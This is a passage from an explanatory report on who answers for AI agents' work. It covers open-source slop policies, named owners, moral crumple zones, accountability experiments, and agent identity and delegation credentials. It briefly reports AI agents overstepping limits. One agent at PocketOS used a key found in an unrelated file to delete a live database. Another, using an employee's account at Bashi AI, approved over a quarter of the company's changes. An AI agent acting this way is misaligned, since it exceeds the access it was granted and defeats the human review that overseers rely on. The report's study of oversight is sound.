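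That fits the maintainers' accounts, but the method can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in 2025. The merge rate may be lower because one-time contributors sent worse work, or because projects became stricter with strangers, including those who sent good work.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) counted only pull requests whose title or label explicitly used a term such as "slop". It found 1,786 of them across 10,000 popular projects, from 1,074 accounts. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026, then stayed about the same until the data end in July.

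Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had anything labeled as slop, and two of them accounted for 42% of the total. Most projects don't label slop, so the true number is higher, and some of the growth may reflect the word becoming more popular. Maintainers closed half of the unmerged pull requests within about six hours, but even quick rejections take time. At Archestra, an open-source project that offered bounties, one team member spent half a day every week clearing out untested pull requests and invented issues. The project received 27 pull requests for a single issue.

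### Workslop in offices

An office worker can't easily dismiss a colleague's report the way a maintainer can close a stranger's pull request without comment. *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful. The researchers are from BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, and Stanford University.

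The researchers surveyed 1,150 full-time employees in the United States and asked whether they had received such work in the past month. Forty percent said they had, and estimated that each case took almost two hours to deal with. Using the respondents' salaries, the researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee. For a company of 10,000 people, with 41% affected, that comes to about $9 million a year.

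The survey is decent evidence that many people think they receive workslop, but weak evidence of what it costs. The $9 million total depends on people's memories of how long they spent and their guesses about whether AI had written something. The survey didn't measure how much time colleagues lost to bad work before AI. It also left out the time that senders saved, so the total is a cost to recipients, and the company as a whole may have lost less. BetterUp also has an interest in employers believing that their staff work together poorly.

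In a later survey, *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) made a similar complaint. They said AI moved work to the recipient, who had to verify claims, cut unnecessary text or redo the task. One objected to colleagues who label a document as AI-generated and ask the reader to check it, "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!" Such disclosure is honest, but it doesn't reduce the reader's work. Another respondent would be "on guard for any future work from that person", so the sender may eventually lose colleagues' trust.

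That depends on colleagues being able to tell when AI wrote something. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) describes workers who edit AI-generated text to remove its telltale signs, and even add small mistakes, so that it looks as if a person wrote it. This can take considerable effort but doesn't make the content more accurate. It also means readers can no longer use signs of effort to judge quickly whether anyone has thought about a document.

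In August 2025, editors of English Wikipedia adopted a rule to reduce the work of judging AI-generated articles. Administrators can now delete such an article without the usual week of discussion if it shows clear signs that nobody reviewed it, such as sentences a chatbot addressed to its user or references to publications that don't exist. The rule places little burden on careful writers, who will have removed these signs when reading their own articles, but careless writers who know what administrators look for will remove them too.

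### What the rules require

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and found AI policies in 245. This is broadly in line with the earlier finding that most projects had no guidelines on agents. They added the policies of 36 other well-known projects and organisations. Of the 281 policies, 83% permit or encourage AI-assisted code and 15% forbid it. About two-thirds require a person to be closely involved, for instance by reviewing and testing the code, and almost half require disclosure.

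| Rule | How a project can enforce it | Cost to honest contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose any use of AI | Mostly by trust; maintainers can ask | Extra suspicion, and different instructions in every project |
| Understand the work and vouch for it | Maintainers ask questions during review | Time to study the code, if they don't already know it |
| Limit open pull requests per person | Software can count them | Productive people have to wait |
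| Get approval first, or have a record of accepted work | Software can check the record or look for a linked discussion | Newcomers have fewer ways to prove themselves |
| No autonomous agents | Maintainers look for bot-like behaviour and ban accounts | Some risk of a mistaken ban |
| No AI-written code | Maintainers judge by appearance | People lose a useful tool, and may face false accusations |
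| No outside code | Software closes every pull request | They can't contribute code at all |

The rules on vouching come closest to assigning ownership. Mastodon, a social network, calls the human contributor "the sole party responsible for the contribution". Under the policy of webpack, a tool for building websites, the contributor "is always the author and is fully accountable". Ghostty requires contributors to be able to explain their changes "without the aid of AI tools". None of the 281 policies says that contributors are not accountable, but more than half don't mention accountability.

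These rules make someone answer for a contribution during review, but they do less to establish who will repair it a year later, when the contributor may have left. The policy for Godot, a program for making video games, addresses later repairs more directly. Godot (2026) calls for every contribution to come from a person who can take responsibility for the code and is "able and willing to fix it when needed". The policy automatically bans autonomous agents, allows AI only for minor help such as completing a line, and requires anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests to get permission for new features.

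Godot's maintainers also say that reviewing agents' work is demoralising because a reviewer who corrects a newcomer may be training a future maintainer, but if the newcomer just passes the comments to an agent, the reviewer spends the same time without training anyone.

Some policies limit the number of contributions. According to a guide by Scientific Python, a community of developers of scientific software, the package manager Homebrew allows each person one open AI-assisted pull request at a time. The guide also cites a "golden rule" shared by curl and the compiler project LLVM, under which a project should gain more from a contribution than it spends on reviewing it. This rule is hard for contributors to apply because they often don't know how long a review will take or whether the project wants the change.

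### Is there any sign that they work?

There is little direct evidence about whether these policies work. Most dedicated policy files date from 2026, and Hora and colleagues leave open whether the countermeasures reduce slop or discourage good contributors. Raskin and colleagues found that their monthly counts stopped rising in the summer of 2026, but they don't link the counts to the projects' policies. The counts may also have levelled off because agents improved or because maintainers stopped bothering with labels.

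There is more data on disclosure than on any other rule, and it isn't encouraging. In Raskin and colleagues' sample, contributors disclosed AI use from the start in 14% of the pull requests, and in under 2% more after a maintainer asked. These figures don't measure compliance with disclosure rules, because some of the projects may not have had any, and disclosed work may be less likely to be labeled slop. Still, a maintainer can't assume that a pull request without a disclosure was written by hand.

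*A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) looked for AI markers in 589,798 commits to software that many other programs depend on. The share with a marker rose from 0.5% in August 2025 to 5.3% in July 2026. Much of the rise in February and March came from a credit line associated with one tool, Claude Code. Some agents add such lines by default, so the share depends partly on the tools' settings and is weak evidence of how honestly people disclose AI use. Nobody knows how many of the unmarked commits involved AI.

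Projects also set contradictory rules on disclosure. The Python project RustPython asks for a line naming the AI tool in each commit, while Requests, also a Python project, tells contributors to "remove any LLM co-author tags and take full ownership of every line". Where a project closes AI-generated work on sight, dishonest contributors have a strong incentive to hide their use of AI, so the rule mostly catches people who disclose it.

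Maintainers who can't rely on disclosure have to guess whether a pull request is AI-generated. They gave "looks AI-generated" as a reason for 117 of the pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' study, and bots gave it for another 54. Contributors protested in only 4% of all cases, which suggests that false accusations are uncommon, but a beginner who has been wrongly accused may leave instead of protesting.

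Bans deter people who value their account or reputation. They do less against an agent whose operator is anonymous. The agent MJ Rathbun, for example, kept submitting code elsewhere after matplotlib turned it away. The AI project llama.cpp directly tells autonomous agents to remove it from their list of targets. This takes little effort and may stop some of them, but only if they read the instruction and follow it. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes firmer tools, such as temporary limits on what certain users can do in a project.

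Some projects screen contributors by their record, which takes time to build. Archestra tried a bot that scored people by their merged pull requests and other signals, but found that it didn't stop the spam. Stricter rules can shut out legitimate contributors. The note-taking app Joplin announced in *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused* that it would accept code only from long-term contributors, and someone who had contributed for a year replied to ask whether they still qualified.

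Closing a project to outside code stops all outside pull requests, good and bad. Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers and surveyed 229 people who work on open-source software. They found that communities tend to choose low-effort defences, which protect reviewers now but make it hard to stay open to newcomers. If a project has fewer maintainers in five years as a result, it will have less time for review than it has today. The rules are too new for anyone to have observed this, but Jazzband shows how fragile a project is when too much depends on one person.

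### People send bad work too

One objection is that people caused these problems before AI did. *Context for the Agent, Ownership for the Human*, a post by the AI coding tool company Continue, describes how Hacktoberfest, an annual event, led people to flood projects with trivial changes such as extra spaces. Stenberg gave "humans doing worse than ever" as one of his reasons for ending curl's bounty. Godot's maintainers admit that they were short of reviewers before AI and had managed to ignore the shortage. Ruiz once sent a project a complete rewrite of its text editor because he thought it would be fun.

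The objection is a good reason to be careful about blaming AI for every bad contribution, and Raskin and colleagues acknowledge that inexperienced people may have produced some of the work in their sample. But even bad work used to take people some effort, which limited how much they could send, and it was easier to recognise. Continue points out in its post that a maintainer could dismiss a Hacktoberfest change at a glance, while an agent's change may look fine and pass the tests.

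The objection also supports rules that don't mention AI. A limit on open pull requests, or a requirement to discuss a feature first, applies equally to a careless person and a careless agent, so maintainers don't have to guess which one wrote the work. Curl already treats all pull requests alike. No person looks at one until it has passed about 200 automatic checks, and in January 2026 Stenberg said that slop in pull requests had not been a problem for the project. In the example, such checks reduce the hour of judging to almost nothing for work that fails them. They wouldn't have helped tldraw much, because the pull requests that bothered Ruiz passed their checks and fixed problems that nobody had.

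## Does naming one person as owner work?

Policies like Godot's make someone answer for work that outsiders submit. A company that runs its own agents needs someone to answer for their work for as long as they run, and the most common advice is to name one person as the owner of each agent or workflow. Naming an owner does little by itself, so fuller versions of the proposal add written limits on what the agent may do on its own, a way to handle exceptions, a review date and a handover procedure.

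### The proposal in detail

If the booking company had followed this advice in January, its record for the help-page agent might have looked like this.

| Item | Entry for the help-page agent |
|---|---|
| Owner | The technical writer, with two hours a week for the job and a named colleague to cover holidays |
| Limits | The agent may publish changes that follow from release notes, but not prices, refund terms or legal wording |
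| Exceptions | The agent saves those pages as drafts and sends them to the owner, who answers within one working day |
| Review date | Every three months the owner and the manager check the agent's sources and permissions, and whether the company still needs it |
| Handover | If the owner leaves, the manager owns the agent until a successor accepts it in writing; if nobody has accepted after two weeks, the agent stops |

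The limits would not have corrected the refund page in July, because no release note mentioned the shorter refund period. But once the support worker had fixed the page by hand, the agent would have had to ask the owner before changing it back to 30 days. A quarterly review might have revealed that the agent never saw the finance team's memos. The handover rule matters most, because an agent normally keeps running when its owner leaves. Under this rule, it stops unless somebody takes over as owner.

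People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* suggests setting an agent's limits by how hard its decisions are to undo, rather than how routine they look. The PocketOS case supports this, because the agent that deleted the company's database was doing a routine job.

### Owning what crosses the boundary

In a variant of the proposal, agents run freely inside a boundary and a person owns whatever crosses it. Osmani (2026), in *Own the Outer Loop*, calls the agents' part the inner loop. An agent investigates a task, carries it out, verifies the result and repeats until an independent check, rather than its own report, shows that the work is finished. A person then reviews the evidence and decides whether to ship the work, block it, narrow it, send it back or add a safeguard. That person must be able to explain the decision if asked later.

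The same person decides beforehand what constraints the agents work under, how much of their output to sample and which records to keep. Osmani also proposes an "accountability contract" for each codebase, which would record what the person understood when accepting a change, what evidence they had and who was accountable.

This suits long runs, because nobody has to follow every step. But it depends on the evidence that reaches the boundary. The fruit-fly result described earlier would have arrived there as a figure within the permitted margin, and only a record of the method would have exposed the duplicated fly. Hron (2026), in *AI Is Taking Action. No One Is Accountable*, asks for such records, including a log of each step and sources that stay attached to the claims based on them. Thomson Reuters, where Hron is chief technology officer, sells AI tools to lawyers, so it has an interest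 in customers wanting these features.

The boundary also has to stop the agent from affecting anything outside it. PocketOS's agent was supposed to work in a copy of the system, but it found a key that let it delete the live data. An agent that can send email or publish pages has already acted outside the boundary by the time a person sees the evidence.

Even with good evidence, the named owner may not understand the work well enough to explain it. Osmani cites a randomised trial by Anthropic in which engineers who wrote code with AI scored 50% on a quiz about that code, compared with 67% for those who wrote it themselves.

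### Sending changes to the people they affect

Many software projects already name owners in a file called CODEOWNERS, which lists who must approve changes to each part of the code. GitHub sends those owners the review requests. In the blog post *CODEOWNERS for the Fleet*, Pan argues that this works because human authors usually know whose code they are changing. They mostly stay within their own team's part and warn colleagues before changing anyone else's. But an agent told to replace an outdated command everywhere may change 400 directories and trigger review requests to 40 teams that weren't expecting them. One slow team can then hold up the whole change.

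Pan would require the person who launched the agent, the "sponsor", to review the change before anyone else is asked to. The sponsor's name would stay attached to the code, so that someone investigating a fault weeks later would know whom to ask. Review rules would also vary by the part of the code. Generated files would need only the sponsor's approval and passing tests. Ordinary code would need a reviewer from the team that owns it, and code for payments or logins would need a full team review regardless of the sponsor's record.

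For a mechanical change to thousands of files, Pan suggests that one owner approve the rule for the change, somebody check a random sample of the results, and the other teams get a deadline for objections. If an agent changed 10,000 files and got 100 of them wrong, a sample of 300 would include at least one bad file about 95% of the time. If it got only 10 wrong, the chance would be about 26%, so sampling suits faults that are common or harmless.

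Pan goes too far in claiming that separate reviews by every team add no safety, on the grounds that later reviewers know nothing the first one didn't. A team may know, for example, that another program reads its log messages and will fail if their format changes. The deadline gives the team a chance to say so, but 40 teams could also stay silent because each assumed another had looked.

### The moral crumple zone

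All these arrangements end by naming a person, and the main objection is that this person may get the blame without gaining any control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Yet managers had put up with a recurring fault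 for weeks rather than shut down the reactor, and had told workers to take shortcuts in valve tests to save money.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. She objects that the blame stopped with them, even though the control room's designers and the plant's managers had shaped what the operators could know and do.

A company could deliberately create a crumple zone by naming an owner and giving that person nothing else. If the booking company had named the support worker as owner of the help-page agent, without access to its instructions or the finance team's memos, the refund page would still have been wrong in July, and the only difference would have been that everyone knew whom to blame.

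The operators at Three Mile Island were blamed after the accident. Naming an owner in advance at least gives that person a chance to say what the job requires, or to refuse it if they can do so without damaging their career.

### Workers who answer for a system's decisions

Some workers are already in this position. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) held interviews of about 90 minutes each with 16 people in the United States who regularly used AI at work. They sorted the AI systems into three roles.

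| Role of the system | Example | Who decides | What the worker has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Flags possible problems in a medical scan | The doctor | Check the suggestion and answer for the decision |
| Arbiter | Approves or refuses a loan | The system | Explain the decision to the customer |
| Manager | Assigns shifts or ranks job applicants | Formally a person, but the system's output is the default | Follow it, or justify not doing so |

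Bank staff who work with an arbiter are closest to Elish's operators. Lee and colleagues call them "explainers-of-record". One banker said that customers who are turned down ask "me" why, not the system. A loan officer saw two friends in very similar situations get different answers and could only tell the customer, "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry." Two branch managers thought that customers refused over bankruptcies that followed medical bills or natural disasters deserved an exception, but the system gave the managers few ways to add that information or change the result.

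Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which the worker still has to answer for a decision that the worker no longer makes. Before companies introduce a system, Lee and colleagues want them to ask where in the chain of decisions it will sit, who will be accountable for its output, and what those people will need as a result.

The study is small and looked at each role in only one industry, so some of the differences between roles may be due to banking or medicine. Most of the systems did one narrow job and would not count as long-running agents. Still, an agent that settles refund claims would put support staff in the same position as the loan officers.

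*The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a field study with a similar result. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić spent several years studying banking, recruitment and biotechnology, and found that companies expected workers to defend decisions made by AI. Having to justify the AI's answers often pressured workers to accept them, unless the workers kept learning from the people they spoke to.

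Responsibility can also weaken when a task passes through several systems. SmarterArticles mentions a framework in the journal *Digital Society* that calls this a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility diminishes from one step of a workflow to the next. The framework describes the problem but doesn't measure it. Naming an owner for each agent might even make the problem worse, because each owner could blame the previous step, which a single owner of the whole workflow could not do.

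### What the expert panel agreed on

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether they agreed that "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." According to SmarterArticles, 21 of the 29 respondents (72%) agreed or strongly agreed, five disagreed and three were neutral. Amit Shah, who runs the company Instalily.ai, called the autonomous decision maker "a governance fiction" that lets people avoid blame. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement, and Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought that treating agents this way might be fine when little was at stake.

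Most of these experts want people to remain responsible, but their vote doesn't show that naming one person achieves this. One recommendation published with the vote is "Name a human accountable for every decision". The next, "Govern the system, not the agent", spreads responsibility across the developers, the company that deploys the agent and whoever defined its task. SmarterArticles sees a tension between the two, because a company can write down a name far more easily than it can organise shared responsibility.

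The two are compatible if one person can have the duty to explain a failure and get it repaired, while others bear the blame according to what they knew and controlled. In the help-pages example, a new owner who took over in June could apologise for the refund page and correct it, even if the manager was at fault. The arrangement fails when everyone treats the owner as the person who caused the problem.

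### Does accountability make people check more carefully?

A company that names an owner with some control over the work presumably hopes that person will check it better because their name is on it. Psychologists have tested this idea in laboratories since the 1990s.

People check automated advice badly. In *Automation*, a study for NASA, Skitka had 80 students do a simplified version of a pilot's job, half of them with a computer that announced events and told them what to do. The computer failed to announce six of 100 events. Students using it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The computer also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that their other instruments were always right. They still did better overall than students without the computer, because it was usually correct.

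Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then found that accountability could reduce such errors. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that people in this flight simulation checked the computer's advice more often when the researchers had made them responsible beforehand for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In another experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an automated aid to tell friend from enemy in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but making the students accountable removed the difference.

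Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, found in *Automation Bias* that holding professional pilots accountable for their performance in simulated flights made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Most pilots may also have felt accountable already, in which case the experiment added little.

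The newer test by Kupfer and colleagues used a task closer to office work. Ninety-three people, mostly students, each chose five of ten applicants for a job using a dashboard that rated each applicant, then did the same for a second job. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, and participants could find these errors only by opening the detailed pages.

One group learned that European law made them responsible for the decision, and that they had to verify the dashboard's ratings and explain their reasoning afterwards. They reported feeling more responsible but checked no more than people who had received only basic information. Another group learned that similar systems make errors and was told to check all the relevant information, and this group did check more. People who checked more also tended to pick better applicants.

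With about 31 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of responsibility. But the result makes sense, because people who know that mistakes occur have a reason to open the detailed pages, while people who know only that they will be blamed may not know where to look. A company that appoints an owner should therefore also give them a list of the agent's past mistakes.

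### Who the owner answers to

Accountability can improve judgement, worsen it or make no difference, according to a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock that Tetlock and Mellers draw on in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. In some studies, accountability made people take evidence against their own view more seriously. In others, it made them defensive, overcautious or more committed to a failing course of action.

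How accountability affects people's thinking depends largely on the audience and the timing. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, distinguish three responses. People who know what their audience thinks tend to agree with it. If they don't know and haven't committed themselves to a position, they think more carefully and criticise their own reasoning. Once they have committed themselves, they look for justifications. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock called the useful kind of accountability "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience", and added that people must respect the audience.

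By this account, an executive who championed an agent is a poor choice as its only owner, because they have already taken a position. An owner whose boss is known to want fast results will be tempted to approve too much. It would be better if the owner expected a respected colleague from outside the department to ask questions before the work takes effect. These findings come mostly from experiments on judgement that did not involve AI agents, so they are only a reasonable guide.

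Companies also have to choose what to judge an owner by. Tetlock and Mellers compare judging people by their results and by their methods. People judged only by results may be penalized for events they couldn't have foreseen, or may manipulate the numbers. When the food company Heinz paid managers bonuses only if earnings rose every year, some shifted the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. But if companies look only at methods, people may carry out checks by rote. A company could judge an agent's owner by both, considering how many errors reached customers and whether the owner followed up on complaints.

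Whether people ask for help also depends on its cost. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) reports an experiment led by Emma Wiles of Boston University, in which 1,261 managers reviewed documents with planted errors. In the control group, 98% asked for a second review when it was free, but only 45% did when it carried a cost.

The managers saw identical documents, attributed to an unnamed AI tool, a colleague called Alex or an AI team member called Alex-3. The label made little difference overall, but among managers whose companies already treated AI as an employee, monitoring was 16% lower for Alex-3 than for the tool. This is weaker evidence because it covers only part of the sample, but it is a reason to display the human owner's name more prominently than the agent's.

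None of these experiments followed the owner of a long-running agent for months. A registered trial due to end in December 2027, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, will test whether people rely less on an AI forecasting tool when they are accountable for its errors.

### When use grows a hundredfold

An owner who copes well with one agent may not cope with the same agent doing far more work. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* proposes a measure for this called accountability elasticity, which is how much an institution's capacity to explain, intervene, hear challenges and correct mistakes grows as its use of a system grows. The article gives no formula, but by analogy with economics it would be

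elasticity = percentage growth in that capacity ÷ percentage growth in use

Suppose the help-page agent changes ten pages a week and its owner has two hours to review them, or 12 minutes a page. The company then has it write customer emails and contract terms as well, and output rises to 1,000 items a week. A second owner doubles the review time to four hours. Each item now gets about 14 seconds. Output has grown by 9,900% and review time by 100%, so the elasticity of review time with respect to output is about 0.01.

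Stanford Law School gives the real-life example of PXDX, a system that the health insurer Cigna used to review claims. Company doctors reportedly denied claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A qualified doctor signed each denial but could hardly have considered the patient's case in that time.

The article suggests asking who would review the extra decisions if use increased a hundredfold, who could stop the system, and who could investigate a failure, correct its source and answer to the person affected. These tasks grow at different rates, which a single number would hide. One person with one switch can stop a hundred agents as easily as one. Correcting a faulty instruction can prevent the same mistake in future emails, but someone still has to deal individually with each email already sent and each customer who complains. A company may therefore need few extra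 people to stop and correct its agents, but many more to deal with the results.

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that once agents produce more than reviewers can understand, individual approvals no longer amount to responsibility, and that adding automated checks can widen the gap. It proposes that people own whole batches or systems instead of single decisions. Owning a batch is more honest than approving each item in 1.2 seconds, because the owner doesn't pretend to have read everything. But the owner then has to answer for the sampling rate and for how many errors the company accepts, and somebody still has to look at the individual case when a customer gets a wrong refund.

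### When an owner is more than a name

An owner can have formal authority and still be unable to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined what help they received. Advisers had the power to override it. People Managing People, citing a brief by the European Data Protection Supervisor, reports that they found this difficult because they had too many cases, too little training and no guidance on when an override was justified. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides, because each one attracted attention from their superiors.

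People Managing People suggests counting how often somebody has overruled a system in the past six months, and finding out what happened to the people who did. A count of zero is a warning sign, but a low count is ambiguous. Spanish police followed the recommendations of Viogén, a system that estimates the risk of repeated domestic violence, 95% of the time, which could mean either that the system was very good or that officers had stopped judging for themselves. Planting errors in a system's recommendations and checking whether people catch them could help show which explanation is right.

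The cases suggest four conditions for real ownership. They resemble what Passi and Singh say an overseer needs, plus the means to repair.

| Condition | A question that tests it | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How many minutes does the owner have for each item or sample? | Cigna's doctors |
| Knowledge | Can the owner explain a recent result without asking the agent? | The loan officers |
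| Power to stop | Has the owner ever stopped or overruled the system, and did they suffer for it? | The Polish advisers |
| Budget to repair | Can the owner get a mistake fixed without another department's permission? | The support worker with the refund page |

Requiring a senior person to approve every AI-assisted change is likely to produce approvals without review. Senior people usually have the power to stop work and pay for repairs, but they lack the time to check every change. Bashi AI's rule on second approvals came close to this requirement, and an agent using Manji's account then approved more than a quarter of the company's changes. Senior people could instead approve the agent's limits and its riskiest changes, and leave the rest to an owner with hours set aside for it.

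If nobody can give the proposed owner one of the four, the company has named the wrong person. The support worker couldn't change the help-page agent's sources or stop it, but the manager could have made it possible for the worker to do both. Until that happens, the manager should be the owner.

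## How can an agent's action be traced to a person?

Naming an owner helps outsiders only if they can trace the agent's action to that owner. Suppose the booking company also has an agent that updates hotels' room rates on a travel website. One Saturday night the agent lists a hotel's rooms at $19 instead of $190, and 30 guests book before morning. The hotel's manager wants to know whom to call, and finding out depends on records that different organisations keep.

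| Step | What someone needs to find out | Record that shows it | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person authorises the agent | Who let it change rates, within what limits and until when | Delegation credential | The company; the website can check it |
| The agent settles on $19 | Which agent did so, and from what information | Agent identifier and a log of the run | The company, or the firm that runs the agent for it |
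| The website receives the new rate | Whether a person or an agent sent it | Identifier or credential attached to the request | The website |
| The website publishes the rate | What changed, and when | The website's own log | The website |
| The hotel complains | Whom to call | Contact details linked to the identifier | The website or the company |
| The company responds | Who looks after the agent now | Register of sponsors | The company |

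If the agent logged in with an employee's password, the website's log shows only that employee, who may never have heard of the agent. If it used a general company account, as the help-page agent did, someone calling about the action can reach the company but may not be able to find the person responsible.

### Identifiers and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring, and much of the later work builds on it. An identifier shows others that they are dealing with an agent, and can also show which one. It can be a short piece of text in the header of a website request or a watermark on an image, though a determined user can often remove the watermark.

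An identifier can also point to an "agent card" that lists the agent's model, tools and goal, along with its user, developer and deployer. Chan and colleagues give the example of a regulator who hears that an agent is running financial scams. The regulator matches the identifier on the transactions to the agent's card, then asks the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a separate identifier for each running copy of an agent. If 50 copies of the rate agent shared one, the company would have to search 50 logs to find the copy that chose $19.

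An activity log records what goes into an agent and what comes out. The website can log only the requests it receives, so its log would show the $19 arriving, while the company's log might show that the agent had misread a spreadsheet. Chan and colleagues point out that logs may have to outlast the agent, because some harm appears late. If a new agent takes over an old one's memory and purpose, an investigator may need both sets of logs. Real-time monitoring flags suspicious actions, such as a 90% price cut, as they happen, and doesn't require anyone to store a full log.

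### Credentials that set out an agent's powers

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential showing that someone allowed the agent to act, which an identifier doesn't show. The credential builds on OAuth 2.0, a standard that already lets a calendar app read a traveller's airline itinerary without the traveller's airline password.

Under their proposal, a person first logs in with an identity provider, which issues a token, a piece of signed data that identifies the person. The person then registers the agent, which gets a token of its own. Finally, the person signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and can set out what the agent may do. It should also include an expiry date or a way to check whether the person has cancelled it. Before acting on a request, the website verifies all three tokens with the identity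 provider.

The rate agent's delegation token might cover 12 named hotels, rates between $80 and $400, and the period up to 31 March. A website that enforced those limits would have refused the $19 rate, so the token can help prevent a mistake as well as trace it.

The limits are harder to write for open-ended work. South and colleagues consider instructions in ordinary language too ambiguous to rely on for security. They suggest having a language model translate the instructions into formal rules for the person to review. Such rules work well for listing the files or databases an agent may use, but less well for describing a task. For example, it is easier to write a rule that keeps an agent out of the finance folder than one that makes it use good sense about prices.

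Many agents today impersonate their users, for instance by operating a website through the user's login. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends "on behalf of" tokens instead, which name the user in one field and the agent in another. The website can then record that an agent acting for a particular employee changed the rate, rather than that the employee changed it.

Expiry dates matter more for long-running agents, which may go on working after the reason for the permission has gone. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026) proposes keys that expire sooner for less trusted agents. Each key has two time limits. The longer limit ranges from one day for the most trusted agents to six hours for the least trusted, and the shorter from two hours to five minutes. An agent that runs for a month would have to renew its key many times.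 Each renewal gives someone a chance to refuse, unless software approves it automatically.

The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) covers newer schemes. In one, VERA, an agent shared by several people keeps its access when one of them withdraws permission, as long as another independent grant is still valid. That suits a team, but the agent can also keep its access after the only person who understood it has left. Other schemes leave reusable keys with an intermediary, so the agent never holds them. That could have helped at PocketOS, where the agent found a powerful key in an unrelated file, but only if the company had kept that key with the intermediary too.

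### What NIST has done

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) describes a possible project by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to show companies how to apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper consists mostly of questions, such as how to tie an agent's identity to a person's and how to make the agent's logs tamper-proof. It lists standards the project might use, including OAuth and SCIM, which automates the creation and removal of accounts.

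The project would begin with companies' own agents and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so it could help the booking company keep track of its rate agent. It wouldn't help a website receiving requests from a stranger's agent.

Progress has been slow. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a talk in November, says that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses but that the demonstration project was still only planned. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page of NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, announces a summary of the comments and invites more. The page uses "SI", for superintelligence, where the paper used "AI".

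NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post based partly on those comments, warns companies about shortcuts they already take. When people share their passwords with agents, nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. Companies also give agents long-lived keys that work for anyone who gets hold of them. Some safeguards require a person to approve each new access request, but people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without thinking, and the log then contains a named person's approval of something they never considered.

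### GitHub's record of who asked

Software projects can partly trace an agent's changes to a person with much simpler records. When GitHub's coding agent Copilot changes code, the project's history lists Copilot as the author and the person who gave it the task as co-author. Each change now also links to the log of the session that produced it, as GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) reports that Copilot began signing its changes in April, so others can verify that the agent made them and that nobody has altered them since.

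GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026) reports that release notes, which used to credit these pull requests to Copilot alone, now name the person first, "with" Copilot. GitHub presents the change as recognition for the developer, but it also lets anyone who finds a fault see whom to ask.

Companies get a more detailed record. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes an audit log in which each entry for an agent's action marks it as an agent's and names the person who initiated it. If the action came from an agent session, the entry also identifies the session. The log view covers the past 180 days. GitHub advises companies to copy the log to their own systems, but they can't export session transcripts. According to the security company Cantina's reading of GitHub's documentation, the log also leaves out prompts that people send to Copilot from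 their own computers. A maintainer who investigates a fault a year later may therefore have a name but little evidence of what that person asked for.

None of these records shows that the person read the code. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes a rule that helps. The person who requested a pull request from Copilot can't approve it, so where a project requires approval, someone else has to give it. But the approver could also be an agent, as at Bashi AI, because GitHub's records separate people from agents only when the agents use their own accounts.

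### Registers of sponsors

A name in a project's history also goes out of date when that person changes jobs. Some companies therefore keep a register that lists a current human sponsor for each agent. Microsoft offers one called Entra Agent ID, and its documentation describes three roles.

| Role | Required? | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
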